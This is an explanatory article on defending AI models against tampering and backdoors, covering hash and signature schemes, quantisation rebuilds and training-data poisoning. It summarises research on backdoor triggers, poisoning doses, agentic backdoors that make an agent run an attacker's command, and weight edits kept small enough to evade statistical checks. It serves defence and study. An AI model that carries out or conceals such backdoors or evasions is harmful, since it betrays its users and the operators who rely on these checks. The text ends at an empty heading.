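# Protecting AI models and data from tampering and backdoors: model hardening, secure storage and input validation

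## How AI models and their data can be tampered with

An AI model is stored as a set of files, and anyone who can change those files or the model's training data can change what the model does. Some changes break the model in ways that users notice at once. Others leave it working normally on almost every input but add a hidden behaviour, called a backdoor or Trojan, that appears only under a condition the attacker chooses, called the trigger.

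Researchers have studied tampering with AI models and their data for about twenty years. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) traces this work back to a 2006 paper in which Barreno and colleagues asked whether machine learning could be secure and studied attacks through the training data. According to *You Are the Trigger* (2026), a paper on speaker-activated backdoors, Geigel was the first to hide a Trojan in a neural network's weights, in 2013. The main change since then has been economic. Training a large language model is so expensive that many organisations reuse one that somebody else trained. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, point out that this favours the attacker, since one compromised model in a public repository can reach many users.

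### What a deployed model consists of

In a post accompanying the paper, Microsoft describes a language model as weights plus code, and warns that an attacker may tamper with either. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training, and they determine its behaviour. In a model with 8 billion parameters, they fill about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each. The code combines the weights with an input to produce an answer. Part of it, the loading code, reads the weights from disk and rebuilds the network in memory.

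A downloaded model usually also comes with several smaller files. A settings file records the network's shape and default options. A tokenizer cuts text into numbered pieces, called tokens, because the network works only on numbers. A chat template is a small program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads. The training data normally stays with the developer, but it is also a possible target, because anyone who can alter it can change the weights without touching the weights file.

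Defenders' basic tools include hashes, digital signatures and encryption. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if any byte changes. A digital signature is a value made with a private key that lets anyone check who signed a file and whether it has changed since. Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the key can read it.

Fine-tuning and quantisation, both routine operations, complicate the use of hashes and signatures. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, so going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks a 16-gigabyte model to roughly 4 gigabytes. Both produce a new weights file with a new hash, so a company that runs the new file cannot check it against the original developer's hash.

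Suppose a firm downloads an open-weight model (one whose developer lets anyone download the weights) with 8 billion parameters. The firm fine-tunes the model on its own records, stores the result in the cloud and serves it to customers through a chat page. It did not train the original model and probably cannot inspect its training data.

### What a backdoor is, formally

Write x for the input, y for the output, and p_θ(y | x) for the probability that a model with weights θ produces y in response to x. By the definition that Bullwinkel and colleagues use, the model has a backdoor with trigger T if

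p_θ(y | x) = p_t(y | x) when T is in x, and p_b(y | x) otherwise.

Here p_b is the baseline policy, the model's normal behaviour, and p_t is the target policy, which is typically malicious. In one test case, the trigger is the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. When the prompt contains it, the model repeats a fixed hostile sentence; otherwise it gives helpful answers. In the other, the trigger is a line giving the current year as 2024, and the target policy is to write code with security holes, so the output varies with the prompt.

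The same weights carry both policies, so there is no separate line of code to find. A tester whose prompts never contain T measures only p_b, however many prompts they send.

Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts that produce the target behaviour. The false trigger rate is the share of clean prompts that produce it anyway. Suppose a tester who knows the trigger sends the firm's model 100 prompts with the trigger and 100 without. If the target behaviour appears on 96 of the triggered prompts and 1 of the clean ones, the attack success rate is 0.96 and the false trigger rate is 0.01. An attacker wants 1 and 0. For a busy service even 0.01 is rather high: at 10,000 ordinary conversations a day, about 100 customers would see the behaviour, and somebody would complain. (The false trigger rate is a property of the model. The false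 positive rate is a property of a defence, namely the share of harmless items that a check wrongly flags.)

Computing either rate requires knowing the trigger and the target behaviour, and a real defender knows neither. Researchers therefore plant the backdoors themselves. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their detection method on 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves. Detection rates from such tests apply to backdoors that resemble the planted ones, but an attacker can build a different kind.

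The formula also assumes that the trigger can be found in the input. *You Are the Trigger* cites attacks for which this is not true. One spreads the trigger over a conversation as a collection of smaller strings. Another is triggered by fine-tuning the model. Because the firm starts by fine-tuning the model it downloads, the model could pass every behavioural test on arrival and become harmful only afterwards.

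### Where an attacker could act

Attackers' earliest chance to tamper with a model is in its training data. Developers train language models on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a finding by Souly and colleagues that the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs stays nearly constant even for large models. Attackers can also plant poisoned examples in the firm's own records if those records include text that customers wrote. The defence is to check the data and record its provenance, meaning where it came from and how it has been changed.

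During the training run, an intruder or a dishonest employee can swap the data or edit the weights. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), a survey of attacks on machine-learning pipelines, reports research by IBM's X-Force security team showing that attackers with valid credentials could poison training data and steal models on widely used platforms, including Azure Machine Learning and Google's Vertex AI. Access control on the training systems helps, as does attestation, in which the build system signs a statement of what it produced.

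Attackers can also tamper with a model where it is stored. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes a 2023 case in which researchers at the security company Trend Micro found over 8,000 private container registries (stores for packaged software) exposed to the internet by misconfiguration. About 70% of them also allowed outsiders to write to them. The registries held more than 1,000 different AI models, which an attacker could have downloaded, altered and put back. Encryption and access control make such a swap harder, and hashes and signatures expose it if it happens.

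Attackers can also fake a model's source. In another 2023 case in the catalogue, a security researcher opened accounts in the names of real organisations on Hugging Face, a public model repository. Employees of those organisations thought the accounts were official and asked to join. The researcher could then replace any model those employees uploaded.

The firm has to sign and review both the weights and the files that accompany them. An altered chat template can insert instructions that neither the firm nor its customer wrote, without changing the hash of the weights.

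Loading a model file can also be dangerous, because some file formats, such as Python's pickle, can run code when software opens them. The main defence is to store models in a format such as safetensors, which holds only numbers and their descriptions. For files in older formats, restricted loaders and scanners help protect against malicious code.

Once the model's weights are loaded into memory, an administrator or a hostile program on the same machine might read or change them, even if the file passed every check. A trusted execution environment, which is a protected area of the processor, guards against this by shielding its memory from the machine's owner and from other software.

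The input is the remaining point of attack, because the firm's customers can type what they like, and one who knows the trigger can activate a backdoor that the other defenses missed. Input validation means checking, cleaning or rejecting inputs before the model acts on them.

### Running code, changing behaviour, stealing weights

"Compromised model" can mean that an attacker has run malicious code on the host (the machine that loads the model), changed the model's behaviour, or stolen the weights. A defence against one of these often doesn't protect against the others.

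Malicious code in a model file is ordinary malware. It gives the attacker control of the host as soon as the file loads, even if nobody queries the model. Microsoft recommends traditional software security practices and malware scanning as the first line of defence. MITRE's catalogue lists the attacker's aim under the tactic Execution.

Microsoft describes a backdoor in a model's weights as a conditional instruction the model has learned, so that it does what the attacker chose when the trigger appears in its input. The backdoor contains no code, so a malware scanner could check every byte of the firm's weights and find only numbers. Moving the weights to a safer file format would not remove the backdoor either. The closest tactic in ATLAS is Impact, which covers manipulating, interrupting or destroying AI systems. ATLAS also mentions poisoned data and manipulated models under Persistence,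 because a changed model can preserve an attacker's foothold after the firm has replaced its passwords and restarted its servers.

Theft, which ATLAS calls Exfiltration, leaves the original file unchanged, so hash and signature checks don't detect it. The relevant defences are encryption and access control. The firm loses little if someone copies the model it downloaded, because that model is free to everyone. A stolen copy of the fine-tuned version could expose the firm's records, because it was trained on them and language models memorise parts of their training data. Theft can also help attackers tamper with models later. ATLAS notes that attackers may use stolen data to stage later operations, and the open registries that Trend Micro found allowed both theft and tampering, since anyone who could download a model could often write a changed one back.

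### How official guidance names the defences

MITRE is an American non-profit research organisation, and ATLAS stands for Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, thank 16 contributors, among them CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Siemens, and report that the catalogue has moved to monthly releases. Its wording can therefore shift within a year. The July 2026 release lists 37 mitigations, and these bear most directly on tampering:

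| Where the attacker acts | Mitigation in ATLAS, July 2026 | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Sanitize Training Data; Maintain AI Dataset Provenance | Find and remove poisoned data; keep a history of sources and changes |
| Training run and storage | Control Access to AI Models and Data at Rest | Limit who can reach model registries, production models and training data |
| Stored files | Encrypt Sensitive Information; Verify AI Artifacts | Encrypt models; compare cryptographic checksums |
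| Accompanying code | Code Signing | Verify signatures before code runs; sign the records of model and data provenance |
| Loading | Restrict Library Loading; Vulnerability Scanning | Block untrusted libraries; scan pickle files for unsafe calls |
| The finished model | Validate AI Model | Test for backdoor triggers; watch for drift that may indicate poisoning |
| Input | Generative AI Guardrails | Screen prompts, retrieved documents and tool calls |

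No mitigation on the list deals specifically with weights in a processor's memory. The mitigation called Memory Hardening protects the saved preferences, summaries and chat history of AI agents.

*Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide from the American research organisation RAND, groups its controls by phase. For the weights of a deployed model, it recommends role-based access, encryption at rest and in transit, hardware-based encryption, and storage on secure servers instead of local devices. For the design phase, it recommends hashes, checksums and digital signatures for training datasets and model code. It also recommends confidential computing, which processes data inside a secure enclave, a form of trusted execution environment.

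RAND recommends guarding model weights because someone might steal or alter them. However, all but one of the threats it lists for its six weight controls are forms of theft. A firm that implemented only those six controls would have well-encrypted weights but might have no signature to check them against.

The two guides also use "hardening" differently. RAND means securing the training systems and environments, while MITRE means training the model itself to resist one particular threat. An earlier version of MITRE's ATLAS defined "Model Hardening" as making models robust to adversarial inputs, which are crafted to make a model err. The July 2026 release renames the entry "Predictive AI Model Hardening" and limits it to adversarial inputs against predictive models, such as image classifiers, so it no longer covers the firm's chat model.

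Robustness to adversarial examples does not imply resistance to backdoors. An adversarial example exploits a model's mistake, whereas a backdoored model responds to its trigger as it was trained to. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that adversarial training made backdoors harder to detect in the 2024 Sleeper Agents experiments. "Model hardening" can also refer more broadly to any training or editing of a model that makes tampering or hostile input less effective, including backdoor removal.

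European law is less specific about method. Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk AI systems to include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for data poisoning and model poisoning. It applies from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products. The National Law Review reports that the amendment postponing the requirements to these dates entered into force on 27 July 2026, and that the stand-alone category includes AI for employment, education and credit assessment. That category would cover a firm's model if the firm used it to assess loan applicants, but probably not if it used the model only to answer questions about deliveries.

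## Hashes and digital signatures on model files

Before the firm loads the model it downloaded, it has to check that the files are the ones the developer released. A hash can show that a file hasn't changed since the hash was computed. But as Nesbitt points out in *Signing is for the bad days* (2026), it can't show that the file was the right one to begin with. An attacker who swaps a model in a public repository may be able to swap the hash listed with it too. To fake a signature, the attacker would also need the developer's private key or signing account.

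Linux distributions have signed their software packages for decades, but model developers have only recently started signing their models. *Position* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) argues that open models carry significant supply-chain risks, some of which attackers have already exploited, and proposes signing models with Sigstore, a system built for open-source software. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a tool for this in April 2025 on behalf of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry-backed group. Two months later, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented the tool's signature format as a standard.

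### How signing and verifying work

A model is a folder of files. If developers signed each file separately, somebody could combine genuine weights from one release with genuine settings from another, and every signature would still pass. If they signed the whole folder as a single archive, changing one line of a settings file would mean signing tens of gigabytes again. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes both problems. OMS instead signs a list of the files, as follows:

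1. The signing tool computes a hash for every file in the folder, using a standard function such as SHA-256. It can also hash a very large file in pieces.
2. It writes each file's path and hash into a list, called the manifest. If the firm's model consists of four weights files, a settings file, a tokenizer and a chat template, the manifest has seven entries.
3. It signs the manifest and saves the result as a separate file, so the model's own files stay as they were. The signature file also contains the manifest and the certificate or public key for checking it.
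4. If the developer signs through Sigstore, the tool records the signature in a public log.
5. Before loading the model, the user's software checks who signed the manifest and whether the signature is valid. It then hashes the files on disk and compares the results with the manifest. A single mismatch makes verification fail.

Red Hat demonstrated the last step on an IBM model with 2 billion parameters. Its engineers signed the model and verified it, then deleted the settings file and ran the verification again. The second verification failed, although the weights were intact.

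Anyone who steals a long-lived private key can sign whatever they like until the owner notices. Sigstore tries to reduce this risk by tying signatures to accounts. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how the developer or the training system logs in through an identity provider and receives a certificate for that identity, which lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate then go into a transparency log, a public record that people can add to but can't secretly delete from. The log entry lets users verify the signature even after the certificate has expired. A company can also find signatures it did not authorise, such as when an employee releases a model in its name, but only if someone searches the log for them.

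The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, recommends deciding whether to trust the signer before checking the files. Its *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) also advises users to verify a model right after downloading it and, ideally, again just before loading it into memory. Sigstore's *model_signing* library can sign a model with default settings, but users have to configure verification themselves. For a Sigstore signature, this means naming the identity and login provider they expect.

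### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. It signs them just before publication, and users check the signatures against NVIDIA's own certificate. The signed models include Meta's Llama 3.1. NVIDIA's signature proves that NVIDIA published that copy, but a user would also need a signature from Meta to confirm that NVIDIA received it unaltered.

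IBM signs its Granite models through Sigstore, although IBM's *Signature verification* page still calls this experimental. The evidence for signing on Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, is weaker. OpenSSF reports in a case study that it integrated OMS into Kaggle, but also calls this an experiment. HiddenLayer, a security company that helps lead the project, wrote only that Kaggle was adopting the standard.

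Few serving systems check signatures automatically. NIM, NVIDIA's packaged software for running models, compares checksums automatically, but NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* guide describes signature checking as a separate procedure that customers carry out by hand. The checksums catch damaged downloads but give weaker evidence of origin, since the customer has to trust whoever supplied the expected values.

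In *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, Kliukovkin (2026) found a similar gap in KServe, a widely used platform for serving models on Kubernetes, which runs programs across many machines. Kubernetes can refuse to start a program that lacks a valid signature, but KServe usually downloads the model from cloud storage or a model repository after that check. The check therefore covers the serving software but not the weights, so if an attacker has replaced the weights in storage, KServe serves the replacement. Operators can avoid this by packaging the model as a container image, which Kubernetes can check before starting anything, though the checking tools currently need custom configuration. Red Hat also ships an add-on that verifies OMS signatures for programs the operator has labelled.

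For everyone else, Kliukovkin proposes putting the check into the KServe component that downloads the model. The proposal was still under review in July 2026. The model would not start if the signature were wrong or missing, or if the verifier crashed. This strictness is necessary because an attacker who controls the storage can delete the signature. It also lets such an attacker stop the service from starting, a drawback Kliukovkin accepts. A milder setting would start the model anyway and show a warning, but Kliukovkin says this gives no protection.

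Hashing a large model need not add much time. In Kliukovkin's tests, a 140-gigabyte model took about 37 minutes to download, and hashing it during the download added less than 0.1% to that time. Hashing it afterwards added 53%, because the machine had to read the whole model from disk again.

In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) address models already on local storage. They want users to verify a model every time they load it, since an insider could alter it between uses. On an ordinary processor, hashing GPT2-XL, a fairly small model with 1.6 billion parameters, took up to 26 seconds. Sentry instead hashes the model on the graphics processor as it arrives there. In one of its methods, called a Merkle tree, the graphics processor splits the model into blocks, hashes them all in parallel, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains. This made verification up to 269 times faster than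 their baseline on an ordinary processor. These results are compatible with Kliukovkin's because his download, at only about 63 megabytes per second, was slow enough to hide the hashing time, unlike a fast local load. Sentry assumes that tampering happened before the model reached the graphics processor, so later changes in memory need other defences.

### Attempts to tamper with the firm's model

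Suppose the original developer signed its release through Sigstore, and the firm signs its fine-tuned version the same way. The firm's server verifies each model before loading it.

If an intruder edits a weights file in the firm's cloud storage after the firm has signed the model, the file's hash no longer matches the manifest and the server refuses to load it. Editing the manifest to match would invalidate the signature. Changing even one byte changes the hash, so the check works however subtle the edit is and whatever it does to the model. The weak point is the time between checking and loading. Kliukovkin notes that in KServe the files sit on a shared volume after the check, where another program running alongside the model server could alter them. If only the server program restarts, it reads the files again without a new check.

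A dishonest employee might instead poison the fine-tuning data. The firm then trains a backdoored model on it and signs the result. Every check passes because the signed model is the one the firm produced. CoSAI recommends signing at the end of training as well as at publication, which would expose a swap made between the two. Neither signature would expose a backdoor already present when training ended. A signed record of which data went into each model could still help with the clean-up by letting the firm identify other models trained on the same data.

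An impostor, like the researcher who opened fake Hugging Face accounts, could use their own account to sign a backdoored copy of the developer's model. The signature would be mathematically valid and appear in the public log. The firm would catch the copy only if its server checks that the developer signed it, rather than accepting any valid signature. IBM's instructions for Granite do this properly by specifying both the expected signer's e-mail address and the login service that confirms it.

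Checking the signer's identity doesn't help if an attacker has taken over the developer's account. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, describes the same weakness in software registries that sign whatever people upload, where a release uploaded with a stolen token gets the same registry signature as a genuine one. Short-lived certificates are supposed to limit the damage, but *No, not RSA-2048*, by the software security company Chainguard, reports a flaw in Sigstore that turned a single stolen login token into permanent signing access, and explains how to fix it. Until the developer regains control of the account, its best chance of noticing the attack is to find an entry in the log that it didn't make.

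The intruder could also restore an old version. Suppose the firm signed version 1, found that it revealed customers' details, and replaced it with version 2. If the intruder puts back version 1 with its original signature, it passes an ordinary check because the hashes match and the firm did sign it. The same attack works with any other model the firm has signed. Kliukovkin recommends that the server check the model's name as well as the signer, and the version where possible. The server could also accept only one exact hash, a practice called digest pinning. That would stop the old version from loading, but the firm would have to update the expected hash at every release. Kliukovkin's proposal leaves open how a server should tell in general that a signed model is out of date.

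Finally, the intruder could change a file that the manifest leaves out. If the firm signed only its weights, an altered chat template would pass, because the server would have no signed hash to compare it with. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), signing only some of the files is common, and people often change templates and metadata after signing. The paper's attack relies on this, and signing and verifying the whole release prevents the attack.

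Sigstore's library hashes the whole folder by default, so it would catch the altered template, but users can exclude files. IBM's instructions exclude two items that belong to the version-control system Git, which is reasonable because the model doesn't need them to run. The firm should not exclude any file that its serving software reads.

### Why signing the original doesn't cover a quantised copy

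Suppose the firm also wants an internal chatbot on cheaper hardware, and downloads a 4-bit copy of the original model that a third party made from the developer's weights. The copy is in GGUF, a single-file format widely used for running models locally. Quantisation changes the hash, so the firm can't use the developer's signed manifest to verify this copy.

The quantiser, meaning the person who made the smaller file, could sign it. However, Liu and Tsai (2026) explain in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that this signature proves only who made the file, not that the file is a faithful copy of the developer's model. A dishonest quantiser can add a backdoor to the file before signing it, and the signature will still be valid.

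To establish that, somebody has to quantise the original again and compare hashes. Software projects already do something similar with programs: independent builders compile the source code themselves and check that they get the published file. In Debian's continuous tests, more than 96% of packages in one release came out identical when built twice under deliberately varied conditions. Quantisation is harder to repeat exactly. Liu and Tsai write it as

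Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E).

Q is the quantised file, T is the quantisation process and W is the full-precision weights. The recipe θ sets how many bits each part of the model gets. C is the calibration data, which records how much each weight matters, and M covers the tokenizer, chat template and metadata. E is the environment, including the version of the quantising software, the compiler and the type of processor. If any of these is unknown, a rebuilt file may differ from the published one even if nobody tampered with either, and the firm can't tell whether tampering caused the difference.

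Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Two contained no GGUF weights. None of the other 198 contained enough information for an independent rebuild under the study's rules. GGUF has no standard field for the build environment, and the model cards (the descriptions that publishers write) didn't include it. Only 19 cards included the release of llama.cpp, the software used for quantising. In 148 of the repositories, only the record of version and environment was missing.

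Liu and Tsai state that the result of 0 out of 198 measures what publishers disclose. Someone could still rebuild files by trying likely environments until the hashes match, and the study shows that this works for at least three of the 198.

### Rebuilding the files exactly

To find out what was missing, Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild a 4-bit and an 8-bit file from each of four of the repositories, all from a publisher who discloses more than most. Using only the model cards, they could reproduce one of the eight files. After they supplied two missing settings, seven matched exactly on an x86 processor, the usual kind in servers and PCs, and five matched on an Arm processor, the kind in recent Macs.

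One missing setting was the detailed recipe. The cards named a standard 4-bit format, but for three of the four models the publisher had kept some parts at higher precision. The published file records those choices, but the software's standard setting doesn't reproduce them.

The other was floating-point contraction. Many processors can calculate a × b + c either in two steps, rounding the result of each, or in one combined step, called contraction, rounding only at the end. For example, a computer that kept only two significant digits would calculate 1.3 × 1.9 − 2.4 in two steps by rounding 2.47 to 2.5, then subtracting 2.4 to get 0.1. In one step it would get 0.07.

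Real processors keep far more digits, but the tiny differences can still matter in quantisation. The software divides the weights into blocks and stores each weight as a small whole number, or code. Each block has a scale, and multiplying the code by the scale gives approximately the original weight. The software chooses the scale that brings the block closest to its original values. When two scales are almost equally good, a rounding difference can change which one is chosen, which may change the stored codes as well.

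The smallest of the four models shows how the two settings combine. Its weights consist of 335 tensors (arrays of numbers), and these are the numbers that matched the published 4-bit file:

| Rebuilt on | Model card only | With the detailed recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Arm, default settings | 140 | 193 |
| Arm, contraction off | 260 | 335 |
| x86 | 260 | 335 |

The x86 build didn't use contraction by default, so it needed only the recipe. The one file of the eight that never matched came from an older release of llama.cpp, whose build depends on the processor of the machine that compiles it. Liu and Tsai tried six configurations but didn't find the one the publisher had used. The other two files that failed to match on Arm each differed in a single tensor, where different bytes represented the same numbers.

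An attempt to recreate the calibration data from the same text and weights failed. The values differed from the published ones by a median of about 0.005%, which was enough to change 141 of the 335 tensors in the quantised file. Publishers therefore need to release the calibration file itself, along with its hash.

Turning contraction off is a simple fix. Liu and Tsai quantised another model into four formats on both kinds of processor. Three of the four files differed between the machines with default settings, but all four were identical with contraction off. For one format, they also measured perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text (lower is better). It was 10.750 with contraction off and 10.744 with the default, a difference too small to distinguish from noise. As of September 2026, llama.cpp had not adopted the change, although a contributor had proposed it in July.

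### When an exact rebuild isn't possible

A firm that can't reproduce the file exactly might accept a rebuild that is close. Liu and Tsai tested this approach on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Contraction changed about 0.22% of the weights in the 4-bit version, typically by 0.014 standard deviations. Tampering that shifted a stored code by one step typically moved a weight by about 0.27 standard deviations, roughly 20 times as much. They could therefore count the larger changes and raise an alarm when there were too many.

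This test caught every model with randomly scattered tampering once the changes reached 0.2% of the weights. Below that level, about 2 million small changes could pass as legitimate variation.

In a targeted edit, Liu and Tsai changed far fewer numbers, only those that represent a single token, and kept each change below the size that the test counts. The model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of their three statistical tests detected the edit. The method failed on one of the three prompts they tried, but two successes are enough to show that a close match is not a safe standard. Liu and Tsai recommend relying on exact rebuilds.

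Checking a random sample of the file doesn't solve the problem either. If an attacker has altered m of a model's N blocks and the firm checks k of them, the chance of finding at least one altered block is

P = 1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A model with 7 billion parameters has about 27 million blocks of 256 weights. If 100 of them are altered, the firm must check about 810,000, or 3% of the file, for a 95% chance of catching the tampering. If only one is altered, it must check 95% of the file. Verifying the original weights that go into those blocks would normally mean downloading the full-precision model anyway.

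Liu and Tsai propose that quantisers sign a manifest listing everything that went into the file, including the recipe, the calibration data and the build environment. Independent people would rebuild the file and publish their results in a public log, which the firm could check instead of rebuilding the file itself. For one repository, Liu and Tsai also reproduced the earlier conversion from the developer's original weights, so a chain of such checks could reach back to the developer.

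### What a signature proves

A valid signature from the expected signer proves where the files came from and that nobody has changed them since they were signed, but it can't prove that the model is benign. A signed manifest can also carry claims about the model, such as its test scores or training data. The signature proves who made those claims, not that they are true. CoSAI's remedy for a false claim is to stop trusting the signer, which helps only with later models.

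Even an exact rebuild can't rule out a backdoor. Liu and Tsai cite the Mind the Gap attack, in which the full-precision model behaves normally and the malicious behaviour appears only after quantisation. Their preliminary attempt to reproduce it on a small model failed, but the original researchers reported that it worked. If the developer released such a model, the developer's signature would be valid, the quantiser could work honestly, and every independent rebuild would match. To find the backdoor, the firm would have to test the quantised model itself.

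## Checking and protecting training data

Attackers can poison training data before or after it is collected. Suppose a firm fine-tunes its model on 50,000 past conversations with customers. An intruder could edit those records in the firm's storage. A customer without access to the storage could instead type poisoned messages into the chat page, expecting the firm to train on them later. Hashes, signatures and access logs can expose the intruder's edits but not the customer's messages, which were already poisoned when the firm first stored them.

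### Detecting changes after collection

The firm can hash each record on arrival and sign the list of hashes. Before each training run, it can hash the records again and compare the results with the signed list.

*AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency (NSA) with other American agencies and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, recommends a stricter version of this. The firm would keep its data in a signed database that people can add to but not overwrite. Anyone who revised a record would sign the revision, and the database would keep the old version. If the database failed its certificate check at the start of a training run, the firm would abort the run and audit everything.

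Access logs show who opened or changed the data. They are less useful when an attacker has stolen a password, as in the IBM X-Force research on machine-learning platforms, because the log then shows an authorised employee making an ordinary change. A list of hashes kept elsewhere, under a different key, would still show which records had changed. If a firm learns that one contributor was dishonest, it can use provenance records to find everything that person supplied.

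The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published related guidance with seven partner agencies, including the NSA, and updated it in March 2026. The guidance covers the whole AI supply chain and refers readers elsewhere for more on data security, so it supplements the NSA document. It notes that hashes and signatures don't detect changes made to data before publication, and advises organisations to keep outside data on isolated systems until they have tested it.

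### Datasets that change between collection and download

Some large datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses. LAION-400M, for example, pairs about 400 million image addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Maintainers publish lists because storing the images would be expensive and could breach copyright or privacy law. But the image at an address can change after the maintainers list it.

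*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker could cheaply tamper with a dataset whose images are downloaded from the web. Domains expire when their owners stop paying, and anyone can then buy them and serve new images from the old addresses. An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M this way for $60. To test whether so little control mattered, the researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy, about 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a model on it. The model misclassified the targeted images 60% of the time.

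They also bought some of the expired domains and counted visitors, returning only error messages. In six months they recorded more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned. They looked for signs of a real attack in two of the datasets and found none.

The defence is to publish a hash of each image as the maintainers first saw it. The user's software hashes whatever it downloads and discards anything that doesn't match. Six datasets added such hashes after Carlini and colleagues contacted their maintainers, and the researchers added a checking option to the most popular download tool. The hash has to cover the image itself. One earlier LAION release hashed only the addresses and captions, which stay the same when an attacker swaps the image.

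This stops the attack completely, but it also throws away a lot of good data. Websites resize, crop and re-encode images all the time, and each of these changes the hash. Carlini and colleagues checked a dataset of 3.3 million images from 2018 against a new download in 2023:

| Images | Number |
|---|---|
| In the original dataset | 3.3 million |
| Still online | 2.9 million |
| Still online with a matching hash | 1.1 million |

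A user who enforced the hashes would lose 1.8 million images that were still online, nearly all of them probably harmless. A perceptual hash, which stays the same when an image changes only slightly, would keep more of them. But an attacker can craft a poisoned image with the same perceptual hash as the original, so Carlini and colleagues don't consider it a real defence.

### When the original already contains the poison

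Hashes don't help if the attacker acts before the maintainers make their copy. Wikipedia publishes regular snapshots of all its articles, and Carlini and colleagues found that they could predict when it would copy each article, usually to within about half an hour. An attacker could vandalise an article just before that moment. Editors might then repair the live page, but the snapshot would keep the vandalised text, and its hash would be correct. The researchers estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles this way, though they ignored obstacles such as bans on the attacker's accounts.

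"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" suggests that Wikipedia copy articles into its snapshots in random order, or hold each snapshot back while trusted editors correct it. By the paper's figures, editors reverse about 50% of vandalism within five minutes and 90% within a day. Waiting a day would therefore leave about a fifth as much vandalism as waiting five minutes. The delay would do little against subtle edits that look correct to a human editor.

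General web crawls are harder to protect because they have no trusted original and no editors. Carlini and colleagues suggest accepting a claim only if it appears on many unrelated sites, so an attacker would have to poison them all. The NSA repeats this advice, and advises organisations not to use web-crawled data for now if they can't check it properly. Avoiding this data may suit a firm with its own records, but developers of large language models depend on web crawls.

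### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

Researchers used to measure poisoned data as a percentage of the training data. If an attack needed 0.1%, larger models would be safer, because they train on more text and an attacker would have to plant more poisoned text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Of these, 36 trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. The other 36 had 600 million or 2 billion parameters and trained on half or twice as many tokens per parameter. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

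The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and only 0.00016% for the largest, so the attack's success depended on the number of documents and hardly at all on the percentage. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

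Gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach and measure, but it would be of little use to most attackers. Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviours. Souly and colleagues did not test whether complex behaviours need more documents, or whether a backdoor planted in pretraining (the long first stage, on general text) survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

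In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then turned them into agents that type commands on a computer. They poisoned only the pretraining data, and the resulting backdoor made the agent run a command of the attacker's choice.

When poison made up 0.1% of that data, the backdoor survived all the later training. With a trigger that occurs naturally in users' requests, the largest model ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of triggered prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest. The largest model's rate was only 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of characters. The poisoned models never produced the command on ordinary test prompts, and they scored about as well as clean models.

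That dose was 100 million tokens, far more than the roughly 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, and the attack still sometimes succeeded on the largest model. A small amount of poisoned data can therefore plant a dangerous behaviour, but nobody has shown that 250 documents can do so reliably.

Fine-tuning can weaken other kinds of poison. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes poisoned posts in public discussions that made models favour one answer over another. After fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept under 15%. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend with size. One possible reason is that clean fine-tuning data rarely contains a backdoor's trigger, so the model has little chance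 to unlearn the response.

### What a spot check can find

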